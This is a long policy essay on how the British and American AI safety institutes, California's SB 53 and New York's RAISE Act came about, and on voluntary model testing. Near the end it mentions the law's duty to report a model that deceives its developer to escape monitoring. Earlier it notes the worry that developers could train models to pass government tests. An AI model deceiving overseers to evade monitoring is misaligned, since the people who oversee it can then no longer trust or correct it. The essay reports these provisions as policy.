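Hogarth calculated that his team's combined experience of frontier AI had grown from three years to more than 50 in 11 weeks. This is an odd measure of expertise, but the staff list is good evidence that outside organizations had trained people a government could hire quickly. These organizations' contribution to building the taskforce is easier to document than any part they had in the decision to create it.

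Sunak held the summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, and Clifford led the negotiations. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, and the governments commissioned a scientific report on them, which Bengio would chair. On the second day, a smaller group of countries, without China, agreed with nine developers that governments would test the next generation of models before release. The nine were the seven companies that had made commitments at the White House in July, plus the French company Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI.

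The taskforce then became the AI Safety Institute, keeping its research team, chair and advisory board. A week later Clifford and Emran Mian, a senior official, gave evidence to MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, recorded in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). Mian gave three reasons for having the institute: developers had a commercial incentive to rush, they should not be "marking their own homework", and the science of testing was young enough to need public money.

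Some civil society groups had complained that they were left out of the summit and that it neglected present harms. Mian thought reports of a split between the two camps were "massively oversold". Clifford pointed out that the institute's researchers had demonstrated a biased model at the summit, which gave less ambitious advice when the user seemed to be working class.

### The American institute

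The American institute had no equivalent of Hogarth, and its origins are harder to trace. One of the earliest prominent proposals to build up NIST's testing of AI came from a developer, Anthropic, which urged Congress in April 2023 to give the agency another $15 million for measuring AI systems. Outsiders such as Alstott were asking for similar work but did not necessarily want NIST to do it.

Executive Order 14110, signed two days before the summit, directed NIST to write guidelines for testing AI, so the agency already had a reason to expand. IET's *UK and US launch AI safety institutes* reported that the Biden administration announced the American institute during the summit. Sunak had announced his plan for the British one less than a week earlier, which left very little time to copy it, so the two governments had more likely been coordinating. TIME's profile of Clifford, however, describes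 the American institute as an imitation of the British one.

The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House in February 2024. Outside organizations had more influence on its research staff. In April Christiano, by then an adviser to the British institute, became the American institute's head of AI safety. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, a hostile article from March 2024, had repeated a report by the technology site VentureBeat that NIST employees were close to mutiny over his expected appointment. Christiano had gained some of his expertise at OpenAI, which shows how hard it can be to separate outsiders from developers.

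Leaders of both parties on the House Science Committee had raised a different objection in December 2023, when they wrote to NIST's director to ask how the new institute would choose the outside groups it planned to fund. News reports connected the letter to a planned partnership with RAND. The members were concerned that NIST had not announced an open competition and thought much AI safety research lacked criticism from independent experts. Without a competition, RAND could have been paid to carry out an executive order it had helped write.

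Hogarth could build a team largely from scratch, with the prime minister's backing. Outsiders who joined NIST entered an agency that already had its own career scientists, a reputation for neutrality and a committee in Congress watching its grants. The British route gave outsiders more control and let them move faster, but it required a head of government who was personally interested. In the United States, proposals could go through several offices, and no single outsider can claim as much credit for the result.

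### New names and different fortunes

Both institutes survived a change of governing party. The British institute continued under Labour after Sunak lost the general election of July 2024. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, notes that it became the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025. Ministers told it to concentrate on serious security risks and crime, and to leave aside bias, which had been among its original priorities. Critics who feared in 2023 that catastrophic risk would draw attention away from present harms can point to this decision, though an elected government made it after most of the original political leadership had gone.

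The American institute changed more than the British one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The federal government had adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the phrase more aspirational than accurate.

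| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Original form | A new unit in the science ministry, with an outsider as chair | A new unit in NIST, with a White House official as director |
| Current name | AI Security Institute | CAISSI |
| Current work | Testing and research on serious security risks | Voluntary standards, tests for national security risks, and comparisons with foreign models |
| Annual budget in 2026 | About $80 million | Up to $10 million |
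| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |

CAISSI still tests models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, under the mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. But it must also be industry's main point of contact in the government and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. NIST (2026) listed the center's priorities in March 2026, starting with the adoption of AI throughout the American economy. The outsiders who wanted a government testing body still have one, but few of them would have asked for these other duties.

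The center has also struggled to keep a leader. In April 2026 one director lost the job within days of getting it. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In November an Associated Press investigation found that the center still had no permanent head (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Two former officials told the reporter that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that this could lead the center to soften its findings to please the industry, while others hope that it will bring more attention and money.

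The same investigation described the center as tiny and reported that it had stopped publishing its research. The claim about publishing seems too broad, because NIST lists newer items under the CAISSI name, including guidance on responding to incidents and a draft on evaluations that is open for public comment until February 2027. Congress's narrower complaint in August concerned the center's reports on how safely particular systems performed.

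The Associated Press put the American institute's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British one, which implies roughly $80 million for Britain. By 2025 the British institute had more than 100 technical staff. Mian told MPs that the often-quoted £100 million from 2023 covered two financial years, and that the government planned to continue that level of funding until 2030.

Congress may establish the American center in law. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would do so, with $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it until members had a better idea of the cost. The bill would also rename the center again, as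 the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

### Access by permission

Neither institute could compel a developer to hand over a model when it was founded, and neither appears able to now. The British government wrote in its institute's founding paper that the institute was "not a regulator" and would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model. The institute's access to models depended on the pledges Sunak had obtained. When an MP asked about the Bletchley testing agreement, Clifford replied that companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

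The British government soon learned that it had little power to make AI companies share their models. In June 2023 Sunak announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give "early or priority access" to their models, but nobody had settled what that meant. According to TIME, officials then asked for the model weights, which would have let them study a model's inner workings. The companies refused, partly because giving the weights to one government would make it harder to refuse others. Officials dropped the request and privately admitted that it had been a mistake.

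That November, Clifford gave MPs a milder account, saying the government was not asking for full weights "at this stage" because it could do its tests without them. Both accounts may be accurate, since the institute was then testing models much as a member of the public would use them, but only TIME's includes the companies' earlier refusal.

The two sides also compromised on secrecy. Officials worried that a developer could watch the tests and train its model to pass them. The companies agreed to keep no logs of the institute's tests on their servers, and the testers agreed not to enter classified information. The testers could check whether a model could help with a dangerous virus by asking it about a harmless one that required the same skills. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME that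 it was hard to avoid needing good relations with developers "in a purely voluntary regime".

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, which could have given the institute a legal right to information. Ritchie and colleagues found that the government had still not acted by July 2025, and they suggest that it feared losing foreign investment. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had warned the previous government in 2024 against moving too slowly. Outside organizations helped Britain get an institute but have not won a law that would let it insist on access.

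The American government had more legal power while Executive Order 14110 was in force, but the order's reporting duty did not oblige developers to submit models for testing. The institute has always gained access to models through agreements. The Trump administration renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to suit its priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. President Trump's 2026 order on frontier AI also leaves testing voluntary.

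Voluntary access can still be extensive. By May 2026 the American center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which show testers more of what a model can do than the public version would. Developers have some reason to cooperate, because government scientists know about threats that companies cannot legally study in detail, but a developer with something to hide would have the strongest reason to refuse.

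### Records that would settle the credit

For Britain, the most useful documents would be the drafts of the taskforce's aims from March to June 2023, Clifford's advice to ministers and the official minutes of the May meeting. If the drafts began to emphasize safety before the chief executives visited, Clifford, Hogarth or officials such as Rajkumar probably deserve more of the credit. If they changed only afterward, there is a stronger case for crediting the developers and the Center for AI Safety's declaration. British departments normally pass files to the National Archives within 20 years, though freedom of information requests may make some public sooner.

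The American record would have to include messages from NIST and the Commerce Department in the summer and autumn of 2023. These should show who suggested putting the institute in NIST, and whether officials were working from Anthropic's proposal, a think tank's or their own. Correspondence with London would show how closely the two governments coordinated their announcements. Any draft award to RAND, with NIST's reasons for choosing it, would help answer the question the House Science Committee asked in 2023.

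## How California went from a vetoed bill to SB 53

The British and American institutes can test unreleased models only when developers agree. In California, State Senator Scott Wiener tried to make safety duties compulsory. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, on September 29, 2024, and signed a much weaker one, SB 53, exactly a year later. Outside organizations sponsored both bills, so comparing them gives a fair idea of what those organizations gave up to get a law.

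### SB 1047 and the veto

The sponsors of SB 1047 were Encode (then called Encode Justice), Economic Security California Action, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, according to *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

Their bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (September 11, 2025), an analysis of the later bill, also summarizes the earlier one. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed a safety plan, protection against hackers and a way to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable "critical harm", such as a major cyberattack. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk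 of such harm. An outside auditor would have checked compliance, and a new state board would have kept the rules up to date. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer meant to train a covered model.

Developers would also have faced penalties if a model killed or injured people, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for a repeat offense. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that the state attorney general could also have held developers liable.

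Much of Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, fought the bill (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Google and Meta also opposed it, but xAI's Elon Musk said California should probably pass it.

Anthropic's position changed during the summer of 2024. In July it wrote to the legislature that it would support SB 1047 only with amendments, and in particular wanted the state to penalize harm after the fact instead of policing safety plans in advance. Wiener amended the bill in August after what Nathan Calvin, who then worked for one of its sponsors, called "productive conversations" with industry, academics and open-source developers (*SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*). A few days later Amodei wrote to Newsom that the new version's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain and did not formally endorse it. In a 2025 interview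 with the public broadcaster KQED, he described the company's view of the bill as "mixed feelings".

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to deciding which models to regulate by their cost and computing power. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill set strict standards for even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not it was used for critical decisions or in high-risk settings. But he rejected the claim that there was no problem to solve, and agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He said that any California law had to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

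Wiener replied that Newsom was criticizing the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He said he would have welcomed the governor's comments earlier, "when there was time to make changes to the bill".

Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047 is a poor guide to what he later accepted. He objected that the bill overlooked small models, but SB 53 is even more open to that objection, because it also selects models by computing power and puts most of its duties on the richest developers. The bills differ mainly in what they require of developers, so Newsom's dislike of SB 1047's strict requirements probably mattered more than his dislike of its computing threshold.

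### What the governor's experts recommended

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a September 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, Newsom asked the group for a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, a phrase close to one in his veto message. The group published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version on June 17, and did not endorse any particular bill.

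The group summed up its approach as "trust but verify". Developers know the most about their own models, so it wanted them to disclose how they assess and reduce risks. It compared a lack of disclosure to the tobacco industry's concealment of its knowledge that smoking causes cancer. It also recommended that developers report serious incidents to the government, while users could report them voluntarily. It suggested that lawmakers consider protecting whistleblowers even when a company has broken no law. For instance, releasing a model without completing the checks in the developer's own safety policy could be dangerous but legal.

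Verification meant assessment by independent outsiders. The group argued that disclosure alone is not enough because developers do not fully understand the risks of their own models. Outside evaluators are also more numerous and varied than a company's staff, and have no commercial tie to it. The group thought the energy industry's internal projections of climate damage might have led to earlier action if independent bodies had checked them.

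Like Heim and Koessler, the group saw training compute as a first filter at most, and it thought lawmakers should be able to replace the measure as well as change the threshold. It advised against ordinary thresholds based on a developer's size, such as revenue, because a small company can build a powerful model, and it gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example.

Newsom had asked for empirical evidence, and some of what the group gave him came from the developers. The report quoted OpenAI's April 2025 statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats, and a similar warning from Google about cyberattacks. The group could make its case without building a model, but it relied on what developers had voluntarily published.

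### How SB 53 grew

Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, according to LegiScan's record of the bill, *CA SB53* (2025). MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) describes the early version from February as largely a whistleblower bill. It also included CalCompute, the public computing cluster from SB 1047.

The Senate passed this version 37–0 on May 28. The bill did not yet require developers to publish safety frameworks or report incidents, so the vote does not show unanimous support for regulating frontier models. Wiener added those requirements on July 8, three weeks after the working group's final report.

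One of the new sponsors, the Secure AI Project, wrote that the published frameworks, reports on new models, incident reports and whistleblower protections added to the bill each matched a recommendation in the report. Its letter, reproduced in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), traced other details to a transparency index developed at Stanford. The group also reassured legislators that the duties were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing".

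On July 16 the Assembly's privacy committee strengthened the bill. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the committee added independent audits despite industry objections. The committee gave its reasons in an earlier analysis with the same title as the September one, Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). It compared developers that assess themselves to students grading their own exams, and pointed out that New York's bill, then awaiting the governor's decision, required audits. The audits would not start until 2030 because few firms could do them.

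The committee also lowered the number of deaths or serious injuries that define a catastrophic risk, from 100 to 50, and exempted companies with revenue of $100 million or less. According to the committee's analysis, Anthropic had used the same revenue figure in its transparency proposal nine days earlier.

The bill then got weaker. On August 27 Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported that Wiener was negotiating with the bill's opponents in the technology industry. He amended it on September 2 and again on September 5, a week before the end of the session. The Assembly passed the amended bill 59–7 on September 12. The next day the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 29–8, though no senator had opposed the bill in May. Newsom signed it on September 29.

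### What the sponsors gave up

The table compares SB 1047, SB 53 after the July committee hearing, and the final law, as reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

| Issue | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million | Developers above 10^26 operations with revenue over $100 million | All developers above 10^26 operations, but most duties apply only with revenue over $500 million |
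| Safety plan | Required, with reasonable measures to prevent critical harm | Developer writes and publishes its own | Developer writes and publishes its own, and must comply with it |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, but the developer explains its decision | Allowed, but the developer summarizes its risk assessments |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Developer says whether it has one | No specific duty |
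| Independent audits | Required | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Models used inside the company | Use banned if the risk is unreasonable | Developer publishes its risk assessments | Developer sends the state confidential summaries |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees | Employees, contractors, advisers and board members | Employees whose job involves safety risks |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, or 30% for repeat offenses | $10 million, for repeated and knowing violations that create grave danger | $1 million per violation |
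| Who can change the definitions | A new state board | The attorney general | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
| Computing providers | Must check certain customers | No duty | No duty |

The first transparency version of SB 53 left out most of the SB 1047 provisions that could have stopped a developer from releasing a model. The September changes mainly affected how much outsiders could learn and how they could check it.

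Independent audits were probably the most serious loss. SB 53 still requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators, but a developer could answer that it uses none.

Another major concession was to keep risk assessments of internally used models confidential. Under the July text, the public could have read a developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from models it used only internally. Under the final text, the developer sends a summary to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the summary is exempt from the state's public records law. Researchers and journalists therefore don't get this information, but the state still does, which is consistent with Revanur's claim that Encode saved a provision on internally used models.

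The new definition of a whistleblower excludes outside contractors who test models for dangerous flaws, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted. It also excludes most people who work for AI companies, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*. An engineer outside the safety team can still use California's general whistleblower law to report a violation of SB 53. But that law mostly concerns illegal conduct, so the engineer may have no protection for reporting a danger that breaks no rule. The working group had wanted lawmakers to consider closing this gap.

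Developers also have to report fewer kinds of incidents. The July version of the bill would have required them to report any theft of a model's weights and the first time a model crossed one of their own danger thresholds. Under the final law, they have to report theft only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to tell California unless someone was hurt or another kind of reportable incident followed.

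The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, but in the July version of the bill the higher figure applied only when a developer had knowingly created a serious danger for at least the second time. The first such violation carried a maximum of $1 million. A developer that unknowingly published a document late, without endangering anyone, would have owed at most $10,000, and nothing if it was a first violation and the developer corrected it within 30 days of a warning. The final law has no such grace period and allows up to $1 million for any violation, depending on its severity. It is therefore weaker against the worst offenders but potentially harsher on minor ones. Even the maximum is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the state can fine.

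The sponsors also gained from the final text, which explicitly requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks and penalizes them if they fail. Developers below the $500 million revenue threshold must now publish basic information about new models, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, whereas the July version exempted any with revenue of $100 million or less. However, the law's civil penalties for failing to publish or report apply only to large developers. The final text also kept CalCompute, but the state will not start planning it until the legislature funds it.

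### Who wanted the September changes

Several parties helped shape the final version, though the available sources don't show who asked for which change. Adam Billen of Encode told legislators at a hearing that the last amendments came from negotiations with stakeholders and the governor's administration, according to a transcript published by CalMatters. Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, said that Anthropic gave technical assistance and that Wiener talked with TechNet, a technology trade group, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*. KQED linked to a Politico story whose web address refers to "apparent input from OpenAI".

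In a letter described in Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, OpenAI's Chris Lehane argued that developers following certain federal or international rules should not also have to follow California's. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called this "very disingenuous" because the company had never said what federal rules it wanted. He suspected that its real aim was to reduce the number of bills. OpenAI had also hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with links to the Democratic Party, which controls the state government.

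The July text had no exemption of this kind, but the final law has a narrow one. The Office of Emergency Services may let developers report incidents under federal rules instead, if those rules are at least roughly as strict as California's. The exemption does not cover safety frameworks, and following European rules does not qualify. If this provision was a response to OpenAI, the company got only a small part of what it asked for.

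Trade groups did not get everything they wanted either. In September, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association were still asking for at least 60 days to correct violations, more flexible deadlines for reporting incidents, and no special whistleblower rules for AI. They also cited the working group's advice against thresholds based on a developer's size, and argued that SB 53 left out small companies with dangerous models. Their argument had merit, although the higher revenue threshold also spared some of the industry from the bill's main duties.

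Another trade group, the Chamber of Progress, made a weaker case. It criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs that was in SB 1047 but not in the July text of SB 53. It also warned of heavy burdens on startups, most of which would never train a model large enough for the bill to cover.

### OpenAI's subpoena

During its dispute with Encode, OpenAI subpoenaed both the organization and Calvin, who was by then Encode's general counsel. A sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's subpoena to his home in August 2025, while Wiener was negotiating the bill.

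OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its lawsuit with Musk, who was trying to stop it from restructuring as a more conventional business. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk. In October Calvin wrote on X that OpenAI had demanded his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He accused the company of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics while they were campaigning for SB 53. He also said that he had refused to hand over the messages and that Musk did not fund Encode.

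Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied publicly that Encode had chosen to involve itself in the case and that this raised fair questions about who was funding it. Encode's involvement could justify asking about Musk's money, but it is a much weaker reason to ask for an advocate's conversations with legislators about a bill, unless Musk was involved in them. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, publicly criticized the company's conduct.

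The subpoenas forced a small organization to spend time and legal effort defending itself during the last few weeks of the campaign for SB 53. There is no sign that they changed the bill, which passed, but a developer can burden its critics this way even if it never wins an argument about the legislation.

### What Anthropic's endorsement could have changed

On September 8, Anthropic became the first large developer to endorse SB 53. In its letter to legislators, the company praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and repeated its earlier argument for making existing practice compulsory.

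Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three days after the last amendment, so the endorsement could not have changed the text. It probably did not decide the votes either. One Assembly committee had approved the bill 11–1 on August 29, and another approved it 12–1 on September 11. The bill needed 41 votes in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate, and it received 59 and 29. Anthropic would have had to sway at least 19 Assembly members or nine senators to change the outcome.

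By Billen's account, Newsom's administration helped negotiate the amendments to SB 53. In 2024, by contrast, Wiener said he had not received the governor's criticisms in time to act on them. A governor is less likely to veto a text that his own staff helped settle, and I expect this mattered more to Newsom's decision to sign than Anthropic's letter did. Anthropic's support did show that at least one leading California company could accept the bill, and KQED suggested at the time that it might help persuade Newsom.

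Anthropic may have had more influence before September 8. It had given technical help, and the July revenue threshold matched its proposal. Wiener may also have accepted some changes hoping to win Anthropic's support. Messages showing when Anthropic first offered to endorse the bill, and on what conditions, would help settle this.

### Credit for the law

Wiener has the clearest claim to credit for SB 53. He returned to the subject after a veto, began with a bill that no senator opposed, and expanded it after the governor's experts had reported. He also led the negotiations, though he may not have controlled every detail. The San Francisco Public Press wrote that at a press event in November 2025 he "seemed unfamiliar with significant revisions of his own bill".

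The working group deserves credit for the timing of SB 53's transparency duties and for much of their justification. Wiener added them within weeks of the group's report, and without the report he might have limited the bill to whistleblower protection and CalCompute. The group deserves less credit for the ideas, because SB 1047 had already combined safety plans, redacted public records and whistleblower protection. Legislators also dropped the independent checks the group considered essential and adopted a revenue threshold of the kind it had warned against.

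As Revanur argues, the sponsors' most important contribution may have been the failed bill, SB 1047, because it led Newsom to create the working group. There is less evidence that they determined particular provisions of SB 53. They got little of what they had sought in SB 1047, but their influence was probably much greater than that suggests. Without them, California might have had no frontier AI law in 2025, and New York would have had no California text to copy.

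## How much of New York's RAISE Act survived, and what Illinois added

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill in June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53. The New York bill was stricter, but Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only if lawmakers replaced most of its text with California's. In July 2026, Illinois enacted a third law, which requires the independent audits that California and New York had dropped.

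### What New York took from SB 1047

Alex Bores, a Democratic Assembly member with a master's degree in machine learning, championed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in the Senate. In New York, a bill's sponsors are the legislators who carry it, not outside organizations as in California. Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill* reported that Bores wanted to bring back some ideas from SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed.

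Bores gave his reasons in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. He thought developers had failed to live up to the spirit of their 2023 promises to the White House. He sent the leading AI companies one draft in the autumn of 2024 and another that December, and some replied in detail. Bores said that venture capital groups in California declined to suggest specific changes and that they later paid for much of the campaign against the bill.

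The original text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), clearly borrowed from SB 1047. It used the same threshold of 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". It also required yearly independent audits and protected whistleblowers. The maximum fine was 5% of a developer's training compute costs, or 15% for a repeat offense, half the rates in SB 1047. The outside organizations that sponsored SB 1047 therefore influenced New York's bill at least indirectly. Encode also says it helped pass the New York law, but there is less evidence of who contributed to the wording.

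Lawmakers amended the bill twice in early June, removing the audits and whistleblower protections before both chambers passed it on June 12. Hochul therefore cannot have bargained the audits away in December. Later accounts often get the timing wrong. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says New York initially passed an audit requirement, and a California committee cited the bill as a precedent for audits a month after New York lawmakers had removed them.

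The June bill would still have given the state more control over releases than SB 53 does. It defined "deploy" to include a developer's own use of a model for anything except training and testing, so the ban on unreasonable risk would have covered a dangerous model that a company used only internally. Developers would also have had to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat their safety tests.

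### The campaign against the bill

The bill's supporters included labor groups, startups, some investors and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. San Francisco Public Press (2026) counted 79 letters to legislators, 73 of them in favor. In a poll, 84% of New Yorkers backed the bill.

Several technology trade groups asked Hochul to veto the RAISE Act. The Chamber of Progress called it an "eviction notice" for New York's AI startups, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*, though it applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on training compute. Anthropic's Jack Clark also worried about smaller companies and found some of the definitions too broad or unclear. His complaint about definitions had more merit. The bill required developers to report a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this showed an increased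 risk of critical harm. AI agents often act without a specific request, so developers might have disagreed about what to report.

The best-documented spending came from the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and venture capital firms backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer found that the network signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in 2025 for work in Albany and across the state. One contract covered "hyperlocal activation services", including online petitions and recruiting people to speak about AI. The network also spent almost $60,000 on Google ads against the RAISE Act and between $57,000 and $70,000 on Facebook ads. The Google ads appeared more than six million times. Field (2025) reported in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* that a group of technology companies and universities spent another $17,000 to $25,000 on ads shortly before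 Hochul signed the act.

These sums total roughly $400,000, or less if the lobbying contracts paid for some of the ads. The sponsors claimed in a press release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), that opponents had spent millions. That is plausible because Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Alphabet and Meta were also concentrating their spending on bills like this one. The industry's super PAC was separately attacking Bores in his race for Congress.

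People on both sides also raised money for Hochul's re-election. Bores co-hosted an October event that brought in nearly $250,000. Hochul later took a fundraising trip to San Francisco with help from the investor Ron Conway and the head of Tech:NYC, a trade group that had lobbied against the bill. These events show that both sides had access to the governor, but not that a donation changed the text.

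### Hochul's redline

New York's governor can agree to sign a bill in return for a chapter amendment, a follow-up law with the governor's changes. Hochul received the RAISE Act on December 9 and had ten days, not counting Sunday, to act on it. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, she sent back a marked-up copy that replaced the original text with a nearly verbatim copy of California's SB 53. AI companies and startups had been urging her to bring the bill closer to that law.

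Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had a point, since much would have depended on what the attorney general and the courts considered an "unreasonable" risk. But she could have asked for clearer definitions without removing the duties.

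City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that Hochul treated her proposal as a best offer and that legislators would not accept it. On December 12, more than 150 parents wrote to ask her to sign the bill without changes. Hochul and the legislators reached a deal the following week, and she signed the bill on December 19.

The redline is unusually good evidence of the sponsors' influence, because it shows roughly what Hochul would have enacted if they had given in. She had proposed that developers report an incident within 15 days, and only once they were certain it had occurred. The sponsors got her to accept a 72-hour deadline that applies once a developer has good reason to believe there has been an incident. They also got stronger wording on safety plans and a new state office with broader powers than California's. The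 redline doesn't show how much the parents, Encode or other outsiders strengthened the sponsors' bargaining position.

Gounardes and Bores introduced the chapter amendment in January, and Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026. The stricter original law was due to take effect on March 19, so it seems to have been formally in force for eight days.

### What the final law kept, lost and gained

The table compares the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 (*Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) with the amended law (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) and California's SB 53.

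| Issue | New York bill, June 2025 | Final New York law | California's SB 53 | Change in New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, plus models costing over $5 million that learn from a larger one | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Lost the rule on models that learn from larger ones; gained models that cost less |
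| Developers with most of the duties | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million | Lost developers with little revenue |
| Harm that counts | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion | Gained a lower casualty threshold |
| Safety plan | Must describe protections that would reduce the risk | Must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" risks | Must describe how the developer "approaches" risks | Partly kept |
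| Duties before release | Put safeguards in place; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a report summarizing risk assessments | Publish a report summarizing risk assessments | Lost the ban |
| Models used inside the company | Use banned if the risk is unreasonable | Confidential summaries to the state, normally every three months | Confidential summaries to the state, normally every three months | Lost the ban, gained summaries |
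| Incidents to report | Include stolen weights and failed controls, if they show an increased risk | Mostly those that kill or injure people or cause catastrophic damage | Mostly those that kill or injure people or cause catastrophic damage | Lost most early warnings |
| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | Kept |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation | Cut by 90% |
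| State office | No new office | New office that can write rules and charge developers for its costs | Existing emergency office, with no broad power to write rules | Gained |
| Registration | None | Every two years, naming major owners | None | Gained |
| Whistleblower protection | None | None | Employees whose job involves safety risks | Lost before the June vote |
| Start date | 90 days after signing | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2026 | Delayed |

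The 72-hour reporting deadline survived, but it now applies to fewer incidents. The June bill would have required a developer to report stolen weights if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm. The final law copies California's narrower rule, which normally covers theft only if someone dies or is injured. Gounardes's spokesman told San Francisco Public Press that the sponsors had written the theft clause to close a loophole.

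The newspaper said the same change to California's law turned an early warning system into "post-disaster documentation". This is largely true of New York's final law as well, with one important exception. Even if nobody has been hurt, developers must report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

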